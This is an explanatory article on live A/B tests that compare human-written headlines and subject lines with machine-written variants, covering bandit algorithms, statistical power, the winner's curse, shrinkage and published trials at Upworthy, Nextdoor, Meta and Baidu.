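# Live tests of human-written text against machine-written variants

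## How a live test of two wordings works

A live test, better known as an A/B test, is an experiment in which a website shows different versions of something, called variants, to different visitors at random and compares what the visitors do. News sites use live tests to choose headlines, and social networks and advertising systems use them on email subject lines and ad copy. Language models have made rewording quick and easy, so one of the variants is now often a machine's rewrite of something a person wrote.

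Suppose an editor at a local news site writes the headline "Council approves £4 million plan to rebuild Eastfield pool", and a language model rewrites it as "Eastfield pool will get a £4 million rebuild after council vote". For the next hour, half of the people who open the homepage see the editor's headline and half see the model's, while software counts the clicks on each. After that, everyone sees whichever headline did better. The editor's headline is the control, the existing wording that the new one has to beat. The model's headline is a machine paraphrase, because it restates a particular human text in new words. Machine variant is the wider term for anything a language model wrote, whether or not it restates a human text.

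### From several headlines to one

A test starts with someone writing the alternatives. In newsrooms, a writer or editor often prepares two to five headlines for a story, as Hagar and Diakopoulos found in *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing* (2019). Parse.ly's testing tool for publishers allows up to ten, according to its guide, *How Headline Testing works*. Chartbeat, which sells a rival tool, sets no limit but warns that each added variant slows the test.

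Then the software has to choose which wording each visitor sees. Parse.ly uses a small script that loads before the rest of the page, finds the control headline among the links, and replaces it with the variant chosen for that visitor. A cookie stores the choice, so returning visitors see the same wording.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If chance alone decides which wording each reader sees, the two groups should contain about the same mix of people, and a difference in clicks too large to be chance must come from the wording. Changing the headline at noon and comparing the afternoon with the morning doesn't ensure similar groups, because the audience also changes over the day. Three of the newsrooms that Hagar and Diakopoulos studied still relied on before-and-after comparisons. Staff rewrote the headlines of stories that were doing badly and watched whether traffic improved.

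An impression is one showing of a variant to one user. Parse.ly records an impression the first time a visitor gets the headline and a success the first time that visitor clicks it, so repeat clicks don't count. Some impressions are recorded for visitors who never saw the variant. Upworthy, an American site that often tested its headlines in the 2010s, sometimes put the item under test at the bottom of a page, and its logs include visitors who never reached it, as Matias, Munger and colleagues explain in *The Upworthy Research Archive* (2021). This lowers every variant's click rate by roughly the same proportion, so the variants can still be compared.

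The simplest way to divide the traffic is to split it in half until the test ends. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, call this "explore and commit". They note the drawback that the site shows half its readers the weaker headline for the whole test, and a news story may go stale within a day or two. A bandit algorithm avoids some of that waste by moving traffic towards the better-performing variants while the test is still running.

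Both Parse.ly and Chartbeat use a bandit method called Thompson sampling. For each headline, the software keeps a probability curve for the true click rate. In Parse.ly's version this is a beta distribution with two parameters: α, the number of visitors who clicked, and β, the number who saw the headline and didn't. The curve centres on α / (α + β), the share who clicked, and narrows as visitors accumulate. When a new visitor arrives, the software draws one random number from each curve and shows the headline with the highest draw. Early on, the curves are wide and overlap, so the software shows the headlines about equally often. Later, the weaker headline rarely gets the highest draw, so few visitors see it. Ye and colleagues also point out that with little traffic, a bandit can settle on the wrong headline.

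A test also needs a stopping rule. In Chartbeat's tool, the share of visitors who get a headline equals the level of confidence that the headline is better, and the headline wins when that share reaches 95%. Because close tests might run long, the leader also wins if 20 minutes have passed and the results show with 95% confidence that no variant is better by a margin of 25%. A headline that wins under this second rule may be barely distinguishable from the loser.

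Finally, the winning headline goes to everyone. Some systems switch automatically, while others report the result and let an editor decide. Parse.ly advises weighing a small gain in clicks against editorial quality, since the gain may not justify a change.

### What the numbers measure

Say the swimming pool test ends with 10,000 impressions for each headline. The editor's headline got 200 clicks and the machine's got 230. The click-through rate, or CTR, is clicks divided by impressions:

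- editor's headline: 200 / 10,000 = 2.0%
- machine paraphrase: 230 / 10,000 = 2.3%

Click rates of 2.0% for the control and 2.3% for the variant are ordinary for this kind of test; the average across Upworthy's tests was 1.52%, according to Ye and colleagues. The lift is the relative change against the control, (2.3 / 2.0) − 1, or 15%. The absolute change is 0.3 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but the lift looks much larger on a dashboard. Chartbeat displays the relative figure, and Parse.ly displays the absolute one.

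Lift also doesn't show how many extra clicks a headline brings. A rise from 2% to 2.3% and a rise from 0.2% to 0.23% are both lifts of 15%, but the first brings 30 extra clicks per 10,000 impressions and the second brings 3. If the first pair of rates is accurate, showing the machine's headline to another 200,000 people would bring about 600 more clicks than showing the editor's. The measured rates may not be accurate, though, because a gap of 30 clicks can also arise by chance.

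CTR doesn't measure anything that happens after the click. It also misses the person who reads "Council approves £4 million plan", learns what they wanted to know, and moves on. The headline served that reader well, but they count as a failure. In advertising, CTR leaves out the sale. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Facebook's parent company Meta, describe CTR as a proxy for the real goal, purchases per impression. They use it because purchases are so rare that they give a much noisier signal.

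Publishers have long looked for a better measure than clicks. In 2014, Chartbeat won the first accreditation from the Media Rating Council, an American standards body, for metrics of attention rather than clicks or page loads (Fortune, 2014). Reading time (also "dwell time" or "engaged time") does reflect when a visitor clicks, feels cheated and leaves, but a confused reader can take longer than a satisfied one. Random assignment also makes only the people who *see* each headline comparable, not the people who *click*. If the machine's headline attracts 30 extra readers with only a mild interest in swimming pools, average time per click falls even though nobody read less than they otherwise would have. Dividing total reading time by impressions avoids this problem.

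Engaged clicks are a compromise between the two. Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* defines them as clicks by people who then actively read for a sustained period. The testing tool sets the threshold for its "quality clicks" at 15 seconds. In an example from Chartbeat's guide, 39,084 visitors got the winning headline, 1.12% of them clicked (about 440 clicks), and 83% of those stayed past the threshold (about 360 quality clicks).

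The choice of metric can reverse the result. If 80% of the people who clicked on the editor's headline stayed for 15 seconds, but only 65% of those who clicked on the machine's did, the editor's headline would win by 160 quality clicks to about 150. Staying for 15 seconds is still a weak test, because a reader can easily spend that long finding out that the headline was misleading.

Reporting several metrics together helps, but the results can still be ambiguous. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, tested machine headlines in a content feed of the Chinese company Baidu and found a lift of 2.57% in CTR and 0.87% in dwell time. They take the joint rise as a sign that the headlines weren't clickbait, but that depends on what the dwell figure averages over. If it is total reading time per user, reading time grew more slowly than clicks, so the average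 click led to slightly less reading than before.

### Who wrote the original, and who runs the test

In the swimming pool case, a single organisation, the publisher, writes the headline, commissions the paraphrase, runs the test on its own page and receives any complaints if the winner is misleading. This is the oldest arrangement, and the one the testing tools were built for.

A platform can also test new wording for text that belongs to somebody else. Nextdoor, an American social network for neighbours, emails its users posts they might like, and it used to take the subject line from the first few words of the post. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of those opening words against a line from ChatGPT. The neighbour who wrote the post has no part in choosing the subject line. Google's experiments with news headlines also test new wording for other people's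 text. Baidu's system, as Chen and colleagues describe it, selects headlines for individual users instead of looking for one winner. Several machine-written headlines first compete with the original title for traffic, and then a ranking model picks a headline for each user from data such as age, education, estimated spending and recent interests. Two people may never see the same wording for the same item, so its author has no single version to check.

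In advertising, the advertiser writes the copy and the platform supplies both the variants and the audience. Jiang and colleagues describe how this works in Meta's Text Generation tool, released in November 2023. The advertiser enters a text, a language model suggests variations, and the advertiser can accept, edit or ignore them. The advertiser therefore approves every wording in advance, which Nextdoor's neighbours never do. Up to five versions can run, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing ones to more people.

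### Paraphrases, summaries and other substitutes

The kind of text the machine produces also determines what the test compares. A paraphrase keeps the content and changes the words, so testing it against the original gives a fairly clean comparison of wording.

Nextdoor's old subject lines were "extractive", meaning that software copied them directly from the post. One example from Zeng and colleagues is the fragment "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT's "abstractive", or newly composed, alternative was "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" Nobody wrote the human words to be a subject line, so a test of this pair can't show how the model would do against a person who set out to write one. The two lines also differ in stance, since the neighbour mentions a petition and ChatGPT's version reads like a campaign slogan for it.

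A summary condenses one or more longer texts, and it can change the subject as well as the wording. *Large Language Models for Social Networks*, a 2024 paper on Nextdoor's use of language models, gives an example from the emails that invite people to join. The standard paragraph mentioned lost pets, ladders and plumbers. A GPT model wrote a replacement by summarising the three most commented posts in the neighbourhood, and this summary mentioned lawn damage and home insurance. Nextdoor's editors then rewrote the summary. If more people responded to one of these emails, either the style or the change of subject could be the reason.

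A machine can also supply text where there was none. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet asks its journalists to write a second, plainer headline for search engines, a task they found tedious. Stenbom, Wiggberg and Norlund (2023), in *Exploring Communicative AI*, describe an attempt in 2019 and 2020 to generate these headlines for both new articles and the back catalogue. If an old article never had a search headline, there is no human-written one to serve as the control, so a test could only compare the machine's version with the ordinary headline. Aftonbladet had an in-house expert judge whether five suggestions for each of 62 articles were good enough to publish, and did not run a live test.

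### Upworthy, the newsrooms and the machine suggestions

Headline testing is older than any of these models. By October 2009, The Huffington Post was showing readers one of two headlines at random, then showing everyone the more popular one after five minutes, according to Nieman Lab's *How The Huffington Post uses real-time testing to write better headlines* (2009). Upworthy, which started in 2012, built its whole operation around headline testing. *When curiosity gaps backfire* recounts one early success with a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". Upworthy gave it a new headline, "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The video got 17 million views.

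Much of the research on headlines depends on Upworthy's test records, which are now public. The archive that Matias and colleagues published covers January 2013 to April 2015 and contains 32,487 tests of 150,817 variants, with about 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks. Each variant, which Upworthy called a "package", was usually a headline with an image. Ye and colleagues count 17,681 tests that varied only the headline. In one of these, "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 impressions. Another headline for the same story, which presented Yoko Ono as the only obstacle to fracking, got 34 clicks from 2,734 impressions, a little over twice the rate.

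The archive records clicks for each variant but not reading time, and it lacks the images themselves. Upworthy's editors had no concept of a control group. They watched a dashboard, stopped a test when they felt they had seen enough, and sometimes published a package other than the best performer. The "significance" column does not measure statistical significance, and its formula changed repeatedly.

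There was also a fault in the randomisation. After another scholar noticed that some tests had oddly unequal groups, the archive's creators traced the problem to tests between June 2013 and January 2014, 22% of the total. Matias (2024) suspects that a web cache served everybody one variant for a while, then the next. The research teams that had published causal findings from the archive repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of the findings changed materially. The archive is therefore still good evidence about clicks, at least outside those months. But people wrote all of its headlines, so it can't be used to compare human-written headlines with machine-written ones. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) instead uses 417 of its tests, in which only one of the two headlines contains a question, to check whether a language model can stand in for human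 readers.

Testing had become routine at many American news organisations by August and September 2018, when Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed nine people from newsrooms and other media companies and one from a vendor of testing tools. The newsroom staff said they had gradually learned rules from testing, such as to include numbers and good quotes, or to begin an explanatory headline with "how" or "why". Once they knew the rules, they tested less. Some used the results to train junior writers. Some of the smaller sites gave up testing because they never had enough visitors for a clear result.

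The results also shifted power inside the newsroom. The people who ran the tests (the study calls them "optimizers") could now challenge an editor's instinct with data, which one of them described as an "objective third party". Editors kept a veto over accuracy. Eight of the ten interviewees disliked clickbait and mostly spoke of it as a past practice, though one said that some reporters deliberately wrote "very clickbaity headlines" to win tests. The interviewees' job was headline testing, and a sample of reporters might well have viewed it less favorably.

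In one newsroom in the study, the software put the winning variant on the page automatically. Staff were comfortable with this because writers and editors had usually written all the variants, so human judgement had already come in at the start. Machine suggestions weaken that safeguard, and they reached publishing tools quickly. WordPress VIP's *Title Suggestions* (2024) documents an opt-in feature that proposes titles for a finished article, and Chartbeat added suggestions to its testing tool the same year. When the software also publishes the winner automatically, the main decision left to people is which suggestions to test. Hearst Newspapers tried to protect that decision when it designed its own headline tool. According to the Online News Association's *How Hearst Newspapers built an AI-powered, Slack-based Tool*, the company put the tool in the chat program Slack rather than in the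 publishing system, so that journalists have to assess each suggestion and enter it by hand.

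## What the choice of a winner proves

In the swimming pool test, the editor's headline got 200 clicks from 10,000 impressions and the machine's headline got 230. Whether this shows that the machine's headline is better depends on how likely two equally good headlines are to end up 30 clicks apart by chance.

### A gap of 30 clicks

Each impression either leads to a click or doesn't, so a measured click rate varies around the true rate, much as the share of heads varies in a run of coin tosses. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a click rate p over n impressions it equals √(p(1 − p) / n), which comes to 0.14 percentage points for the editor's headline and 0.15 for the machine's. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

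- √(0.14² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.205 percentage points

The measured difference is 0.3 points, or 1.46 standard errors (z = 0.3 / 0.205). If the headlines were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 14% of the time, which is a p-value of 0.14. By convention, a result is statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which requires a z above 1.96, so this difference is not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to +0.7 points, so the machine's headline could be anywhere from slightly worse than the editor's to a third better.

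A result that falls short doesn't show that the headlines are equal, because the test may have been too small to tell. A test's power is its chance of reaching significance when there is a real difference to find. If the machine's headline truly has a 15% lift, 10,000 impressions each give a power of only about 31%, while researchers usually aim for 80%. A rule of thumb for the number of impressions per headline is 16σ² / δ², where δ is the difference to detect and σ² is p(1 − p), the variance of a single impression. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, the extra 0.84 lets four tests in five get past it, and the 2 is there because both measured rates vary. For a 15% lift from a base of 2%:

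- 16 × 0.0196 / 0.003² ≈ 35,000 impressions per headline

Detecting a lift half as large takes four times as many impressions. Upworthy's tests were far smaller. The median variant got 3,117 impressions, and the site did no power calculations beforehand, as Ye and colleagues note. At Upworthy's average CTR of 1.52%, a test of two variants that size has 80% power only for lifts of about 57% or more. *Design of Bayesian A/B Tests Controlling False Discovery Rates and Power* (2023) calls insufficient power a common and well-documented problem in live tests.

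Low power also inflates significant results. With 10,000 impressions per headline, the gap must exceed about 0.4 percentage points, a lift of 20%, to be significant. If the true lift is 15%, every significant result overstates it, and the average significant result shows a lift of about 27%.

### Stopping when the numbers look good

At a threshold of 0.05, two equally good headlines produce a false winner 5% of the time if the publisher fixes the number of impressions in advance and looks at the result once. Most people check the results repeatedly during the test. If they check at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the false-positive rate rises to about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%, and with twenty about 25%. The rate rises because the measured gap fluctuates as clicks come in, and each look is another chance to find it past the significance threshold.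 If the publisher stops at that point, the test counts as a win even if more data would have brought the gap back below the threshold.

People who run commercial tests seem to stop this way. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, examined 2,101 experiments on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform. In another version of the paper, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, they estimate that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among the experiments stopped this way, the share of false discoveries rose from 33% to 40%. They estimate that a false discovery loses the experimenter 1.95% of lift, assuming that experimenters who think they have a winner stop looking for a better one.

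Even the lower of those two shares is much higher than the significance threshold would suggest. The threshold limits how often a test of two equal versions produces a winner. The false discovery rate is the share of winners that are no better than what they beat, and it also depends on how many of the tested ideas have a real effect. Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, estimated from 2,766 commercial experiments that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. Suppose a company runs 1,000 such tests. Of the 700 with no real effect, 5%, or 35, come out significant. If half of the other 300 also reach significance, there are 185 significant results, and 19% of them are false. Their own estimate was 18% to 25%. Raising the power from 50% to 80% would lower the figure in this example only to 13%, because so many of the ideas have no effect.

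The simplest way to check a test repeatedly without raising the rate of false winners is to set a stricter threshold for each check. With five checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time keeps the overall rate at 5%. Optimizely sells a form of sequential testing, which lets customers monitor a test in real time and stop early. Chartbeat's tool also applies its 95% rule continuously, so unless its calculation allows for repeated checks, the real error rate is higher than 5%.

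### One human headline against nine machine ones

A language model can produce nine paraphrases as easily as one. Suppose the newsroom tests the editor's headline against nine machine variants, with 10,000 impressions each, and all ten have a true CTR of exactly 2%. Each headline is equally likely to finish first, so a machine variant wins 90% of the time.

The winner's click rate is also misleading. Each measured CTR is 2% plus a random error, with a standard error of 0.14 points. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, and 1.54 × 0.14 is about 0.22 points. The winner therefore shows a CTR of about 2.22% on average, 11% above its true rate. This is the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, explain it as a result of selection: a variant can come first because it is good or because it was lucky, and picking the highest score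 favours the lucky ones. They show that with two equal variants the average error is 1/√π, or 0.56, standard errors. It grows as variants are added:

| Variants, one of them human | Chance that a machine variant wins | Winner's average error, in standard errors | Winner's measured CTR is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.56 | 4% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.85 | 6% |
| 5 | 80% | 1.16 | 8% |
| 10 | 90% | 1.54 | 11% |
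| 20 | 95% | 1.87 | 13% |

(All variants have a true CTR of 2% and 10,000 impressions.)

When a machine variant wins a ten-way test, its lift over the editor's headline looks a little bigger still, about 12% on average, because the editor's headline tends to have had slightly bad luck in the tests it lost. Significance testing doesn't remove the problem unless it allows for the number of comparisons. A single machine variant that is no better than the editor's headline has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. With nine such variants, the chance that at least one does is about 13%. Optimizely warns its customers about this with an example in which one of nine variations with no effect is falsely declared a winner. That is a false-positive rate of about 10%, but if the test has only one other winner, half of the winners are false.

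When nine machine variants compete with one editor's headline, a machine variant can win most tests even if the machine's headlines are worse. If every machine variant has a true CTR of 1.9% and the editor's headline has 2.0%, a machine variant still wins about three tests in four. An editor who wrote nine headlines against the machine's one would have the same advantage. Win rates for machine headlines, including those that Chartbeat publishes, therefore need to be compared with the share of variants that came from a machine.

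### How much of the lead is real

Real headlines do differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. The standard way to estimate how much is called shrinkage. It pulls each measured rate towards the average of all the variants:

- estimate = average + α × (measured rate − average)
- α = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the *true* click rates and s is the standard error of each measured rate. When the headlines differ a lot and the measurements are precise, α is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes. When the noise is larger than the real differences, α is small.

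Suppose the true CTRs of the ten headlines vary around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Then α = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.14²) = 0.34, so about a third of the winner's measured lead over the average is real. The measured rates reflect both true differences and sampling error, so their standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.14²) = 0.172 points. The highest of ten will be about 1.54 × 0.172 = 0.26 points above the average, but only 0.09 of that is real. The dashboard shows 2.26% for the winner, but its CTR will settle near 2.09% once the headline goes to everyone. With 100,000 impressions for each variant instead of 10,000, α would be 0.84 and most of the measured lead would be real.

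Under the same assumption, the gap of 0.3 points in the original two-headline test shrinks to about 0.1, and the apparent gain from showing the machine's headline another 200,000 times falls from 600 clicks to about 200. All of this depends on τ, which a publisher has to estimate from past tests by subtracting the variance due to chance from the variance of the measured rates, which leaves the variance of the true rates. That estimate is poor with only two or three variants.

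Meta has tested shrinkage on 167 of its own experiments, each run twice with the same change and a new sample (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*). The researchers used the first result of each experiment to predict the second. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% compared with taking the first result at face value, but it pulled some of the strongest winners back too far. A hybrid version, which shrinks very large effects less, reduced the error by 21%. The repeat results also contain chance variation, so no method could have predicted them perfectly. The paper doesn't report tests of wording separately.

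The inflation also accumulates when a company adds up its successes. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on the design of tests with many variants, cites Lee and Shen (2018) to show that adding together only the significant effects overstates their total impact. A publisher that sums the measured lifts of a year's winning headlines will get a total larger than the actual gain in traffic.

A publisher still has reason to choose the winner. Berman, Zhang and Zhao distinguish the error in the winner's measured rate from *regret*, the amount lost by not choosing the variant that is truly best. In the ten-headline example, the truly best headline has an average CTR of about 2.15% and the chosen one 2.09%, so the regret is 0.06 percentage points. In simulations based on Optimizely's data, with two to ten variants, choosing the variant with the highest measured rate gave the lowest regret every time. The more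 elaborate corrections improved the estimate of the winner's true rate but did not improve the choice.

Requiring significance before switching can lose clicks. Suppose the machine's headline for the swimming pool story is truly 0.3 points better. In a test with 10,000 impressions each, the editor's headline would still get more clicks about 7% of the time, so a publisher that always takes the leader loses on average about 43 of the 600 extra clicks. One that keeps the editor's headline unless the result is significant loses about 410. If either wording is acceptable, taking the leader is sensible. If the machine's wording is a little less accurate, the publisher has to weigh that against the estimated gain, which the winner's curse inflates.

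### Letting the traffic follow the clicks

Bandit algorithms also try to reduce regret. Thompson sampling relies on random draws, while the other common method, the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), has no random element. Before each impression, it gives every headline a score and shows the one with the highest:

- score = measured CTR + c × √(log t / n)

In this formula, t is the number of impressions so far in the whole test, n is the number that this headline has had, and c is a constant that the designer tunes. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose c is 0.08 and the test has reached 2,000 impressions. One headline has had 1,500 of them and has a CTR of 2.0%, so its bonus is 0.57 percentage points and its score is 2.57%. The other has had 500 and has a CTR of 1.8%, but its bonus is 0.99 points, so its score is 2.79%. The rule shows the second headline next because it could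 still be the better one. Its bonus shrinks as it gets more impressions, and if its CTR stays low, it soon stops appearing.

Sending more traffic to the leading headline during a test saves clicks but makes the final figures harder to interpret. A headline that starts badly by chance gets little further traffic, so its measured click-through rate stays too low and the winner's margin looks too wide. If evening readers click more and the leading headline gets most of the evening traffic, part of its measured advantage comes from the time of day.

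Every bandit also begins by knowing nothing about the headlines. Ye and colleagues asked whether a language model could supply the missing knowledge. First they tried to do without readers altogether. They took Upworthy's 17,681 headline tests, trained on 12,376 of them, and had models pick the headline with the highest CTR in 3,263 others. They put the success rate of random guessing at 33.02%. (The number of headlines per test in the full data suggests nearer 25%, so the models' margin over chance may be larger than it looks.)

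When simply asked for the catchiest headline, GPT-3.5 was right 29.76% of the time and GPT-4 37.85%. Showing GPT-4 two solved examples raised its score to 39.96%, but it scored 38.77% with examples whose answers were wrong, so it was evidently not learning much from the answers. Training on Upworthy's results helped more. A simple regression on numerical representations of the headlines, made with an OpenAI model, reached 46.28%. Meta's Llama 3 reached 46.86% after further training on the data, and a similarly trained GPT-4o reached 48.82%. People were no better, doing about as well as guessing in a survey with 4,571 responses that asked them to choose between two headlines whose CTRs differed significantly.

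Even the best of these models missed the winner more than half the time. Some of those misses came from noise in the click data. With around 3,000 impressions per headline, the headline with the highest measured CTR often isn't the one with the highest true CTR, so a perfect judge of headlines would sometimes miss the winner too. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

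A poor predictor can still be a useful starting point. LOLA, the method Ye and colleagues propose, treats the model's prediction as 1,000 extra impressions. If the trained Llama model predicts a CTR of 2.5% for a headline, LOLA starts with 25 imaginary clicks from 1,000 imaginary impressions. If the headline then gets 9 real clicks from 500 real impressions, its estimated CTR becomes (25 + 9) / (1,000 + 500), or 2.27%. The prediction counts for less with every new reader. LOLA calculates one UCB score from the combined clicks and another from the real clicks alone, then uses the lower of the two. This protects against a model that badly overrates a dull headline, because the real clicks can lower the score before they outweigh the imaginary ones.

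Ye and colleagues compared LOLA in simulations with three alternatives: an even split for the first 20% of the traffic followed by the leader, plain UCB, and the model's pick with no test. This is how many more clicks LOLA produced than each:

| Impressions per headline | Even split, then the leader | Plain UCB | Model's pick alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +8.69% | +6.95% | +0.09% |
| 400 | +5.76% | +3.96% | +3.02% |
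| 1,000 | +5.08% | +2.23% | +5.02% |

With 50 impressions per headline, a site can learn almost nothing from readers, and the model's pick does as well as LOLA. By 1,000 impressions, the even split does as well as the model's pick, and plain UCB does better. A small site might therefore gain more from a prediction than from a test.

The size of these gains is less certain. The simulation generated clicks by treating each headline's measured CTR in the archive as its true CTR. Ye and colleagues consider this reasonable because the confidence intervals are relatively narrow. But for a headline with the median number of impressions and the average CTR, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 1.9%. Some of the differences LOLA exploited in the simulation were due to chance in 2013, and a real audience wouldn't reproduce them.

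### Simulated readers

A more ambitious proposal is to replace the readers in the test with a language model and compare its responses to the two versions. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, from Spotify, checks this on its 417 Upworthy tests of question headlines. Among Upworthy's readers, question headlines had a CTR 0.116 percentage points lower than the alternatives. The researchers had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, predict the CTR of every headline ten times and averaged its answers. The averaged predictions were also lower for question headlines, but by only 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect.

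The researchers then used Upworthy's results to estimate how the model's answers relate to real clicks, and corrected the predictions to match. A straight-line correction raised the estimate to 0.056 points, and two more flexible methods raised it to 0.072 and 0.079. The paper describes these two methods as closing the gap, because the remaining difference could be due to chance. But their estimates are still only 62% and 68% of the human effect, and failing to detect a gap doesn't show that there is none.

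The correction is valid only if the model's answer captures everything about the change in wording that affects whether people click, and if the relation between its answers and human clicks is the same in the new test as in the old ones. Past data can show that the first condition fails, but they can't prove that it will hold for a new kind of wording. In one of the paper's simulations, a correction learned from two earlier treatments estimated an effect of about 0.58 for a new treatment whose true effect was 0.72. The paper concludes that tests on model responses are "correct only by assumption", while random assignment makes tests on people correct by design. The second condition is especially at risk with machine variants, because a correction learned from headlines that people wrote may not hold for a model's phrasing.

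In a similar trial, described in *AGENT A/B* (2026), Lu, Hsu and colleagues sent 1,000 software agents, each with an invented personality, to shop on Amazon's live site. Half saw the usual list of search filters and half saw a shorter one. The agents made 403 purchases with the usual list and 414 with the shorter one. The paper reports this difference as significant and in the same direction as the result of a parallel test on two million people. But with 500 agents in each group, those counts give a p-value of about 0.37, which is not significant. With only two versions compared, the two tests would also agree on direction half the time by chance.

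Models have done much better at predicting published research. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, took 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in economics journals. They had GPT choose between each true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. GPT was right 78% of the time on average, but it was almost always right on 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong on 18%. It only had to pick the direction of an effect, and theory and common sense help a good deal with questions such as whether job training raises income. They help much less with choosing between two headlines for the same story.

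### When each version reaches different people

Advertising systems often don't choose at random who sees which wording, as everything so far has assumed. They try to show each ad to the people most likely to respond to it, and the wording can affect who the system predicts those people are. Two versions of an ad can then reach different audiences even if the advertiser asked for the same one. Marketing researchers call this divergent delivery.

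Suppose the Eastfield pool advertises swimming lessons with a human text and a machine paraphrase. Regular swimmers click on either version 4% of the time, and everybody else 1% of the time, so the wording makes no difference at all. The paraphrase happens to mention "lanes", and the system shows it to an audience that is half regular swimmers. For the human text, the share is 30%. The results are:

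- human text: 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9%
- machine paraphrase: 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.5%

The paraphrase has a lift of 32%, and more impressions would only make that figure more precise. The same problem affects a comparison of click rates in a personalised system like Baidu's.

Randomly assigning people to one version or the other before the system starts doesn't ensure that the people who see each version are alike, because the system still chooses whom to show the ad to within each group. The advertiser can compare clicks per person assigned, including people who never saw the ad, since the assigned groups are alike. That comparison measures the combined effect of the wording and the delivery, which may be all an advertiser needs to know, but it can't show which text is more persuasive to the same reader.

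### The better headline and the better writer

A well-run live test with random assignment and enough impressions shows which of the tested texts does better with the test's audience on the chosen measure. If the machine's headline for the swimming pool story wins by a wide margin on clicks, the newsroom has good reason to use it on that story. Regular readers of the council pages might still prefer the other headline, and it might also win a test that measured reading time.

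The result is very weak evidence about who writes better headlines. Even if the test had 20,000 impressions, it compared only one headline from the editor with one from the machine. More readers make that comparison more precise but provide no evidence about the next story, so the sample size for a claim about writers is the number of stories.

A fair comparison would use many stories, give the editor and the machine the same number of attempts at each, and choose the entries before anyone sees the clicks. Suppose a newsroom does this for 100 stories, with one headline from each side, and the machine's headline wins 60 times. Two equally good writers would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, even if the tests used two million impressions in total. The result would apply only to that newsroom's editors, the model and instructions it used, and the kind of stories it covers.

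## Randomised trials of machine wording against human wording

Most published trials do not make that fair comparison, usually because of the human text. They often compare machine wording with something nobody wrote for the purpose, such as the first few words of a post, a template or a blank space.

### Nextdoor's subject lines

Nextdoor ran its trials in 2023, using the version of ChatGPT available then. The control was the site's old subject line, which used the opening words of the neighbour's post. One example from Zeng and colleagues reads only "Good morning neighbors." and another is just a web address.

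Nextdoor compared the control with three alternatives and measured sessions, or visits to the site:

| Subject line | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| A line composed by ChatGPT | −6.5% |
| A phrase that ChatGPT copied from the post | −2.8% |
| The copied phrase or the opening words, whichever a reward model preferred | +1% |

The lines that ChatGPT composed did worst. Its slogan about backyard chickens, for instance, had a click rate 56% as high as that of the unfinished sentence about a petition. Zeng and colleagues think such lines put people off by looking like marketing.

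For the copied phrases, Nextdoor told ChatGPT to find the most interesting part of the post and copy it without changing any characters. The phrase could be about ten words at most, and if ChatGPT couldn't choose one, it had to return the first ten words of the post. It could break off early to make readers curious, as in "Yesterday, my son found a dog barking at ..." Both lines were fragments of the neighbour's own text, so the test compared a model's choice of fragment with a fixed rule, and the 2.8% loss is not evidence about machine paraphrase.

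The system that finally beat the control used one model to propose lines and another to judge them. Nextdoor built and ran it in five steps:

1. For each post, Nextdoor sent the opening words to one group of users and ChatGPT's line to another, and compared the click rates.
2. The researchers counted ChatGPT's line as the winner if its click rate was more than 10% higher, and as the loser if it was more than 10% lower. They dropped closer results, along with posts that had gone out fewer than 300 times. That left about 50,000 examples, and ChatGPT's line had won 40% of them.
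3. They used these examples to train a small GPT-3 model as the reward model. It reads a post and a subject line and answers yes or no to the question of whether the line is excellent. The probability of a "yes" serves as the line's score.
4. For each new post, ChatGPT proposes a line, the reward model scores it against the opening words, and Nextdoor sends whichever scores higher.
5. Every day, Nextdoor checks the reward model's predictions against new clicks. If accuracy falls by more than 10%, it retrains the model.

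Besides the 1% rise in sessions, this system brought 0.4% more weekly users and 1% more advertising revenue. But the reward model was not a very good judge. It picked the better line 66.85% of the time, and if the test posts resembled the training examples, always picking the opening words would have been right about 60% of the time. (Without any training on Nextdoor's clicks, GPT-3.5 was right only 42.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.)

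The reward model also rarely chose ChatGPT's line. It identified 37% of the cases in which that line had done better, and it was right 67% of the time when it chose that line. If ChatGPT's line does better on 40% of posts, the reward model would pick it for about 22% of all posts (0.4 × 0.37 / 0.67). The system that gained 1% would therefore have sent the same opening words as the control for about 78% of posts, and a different piece of the neighbour's text for the rest.

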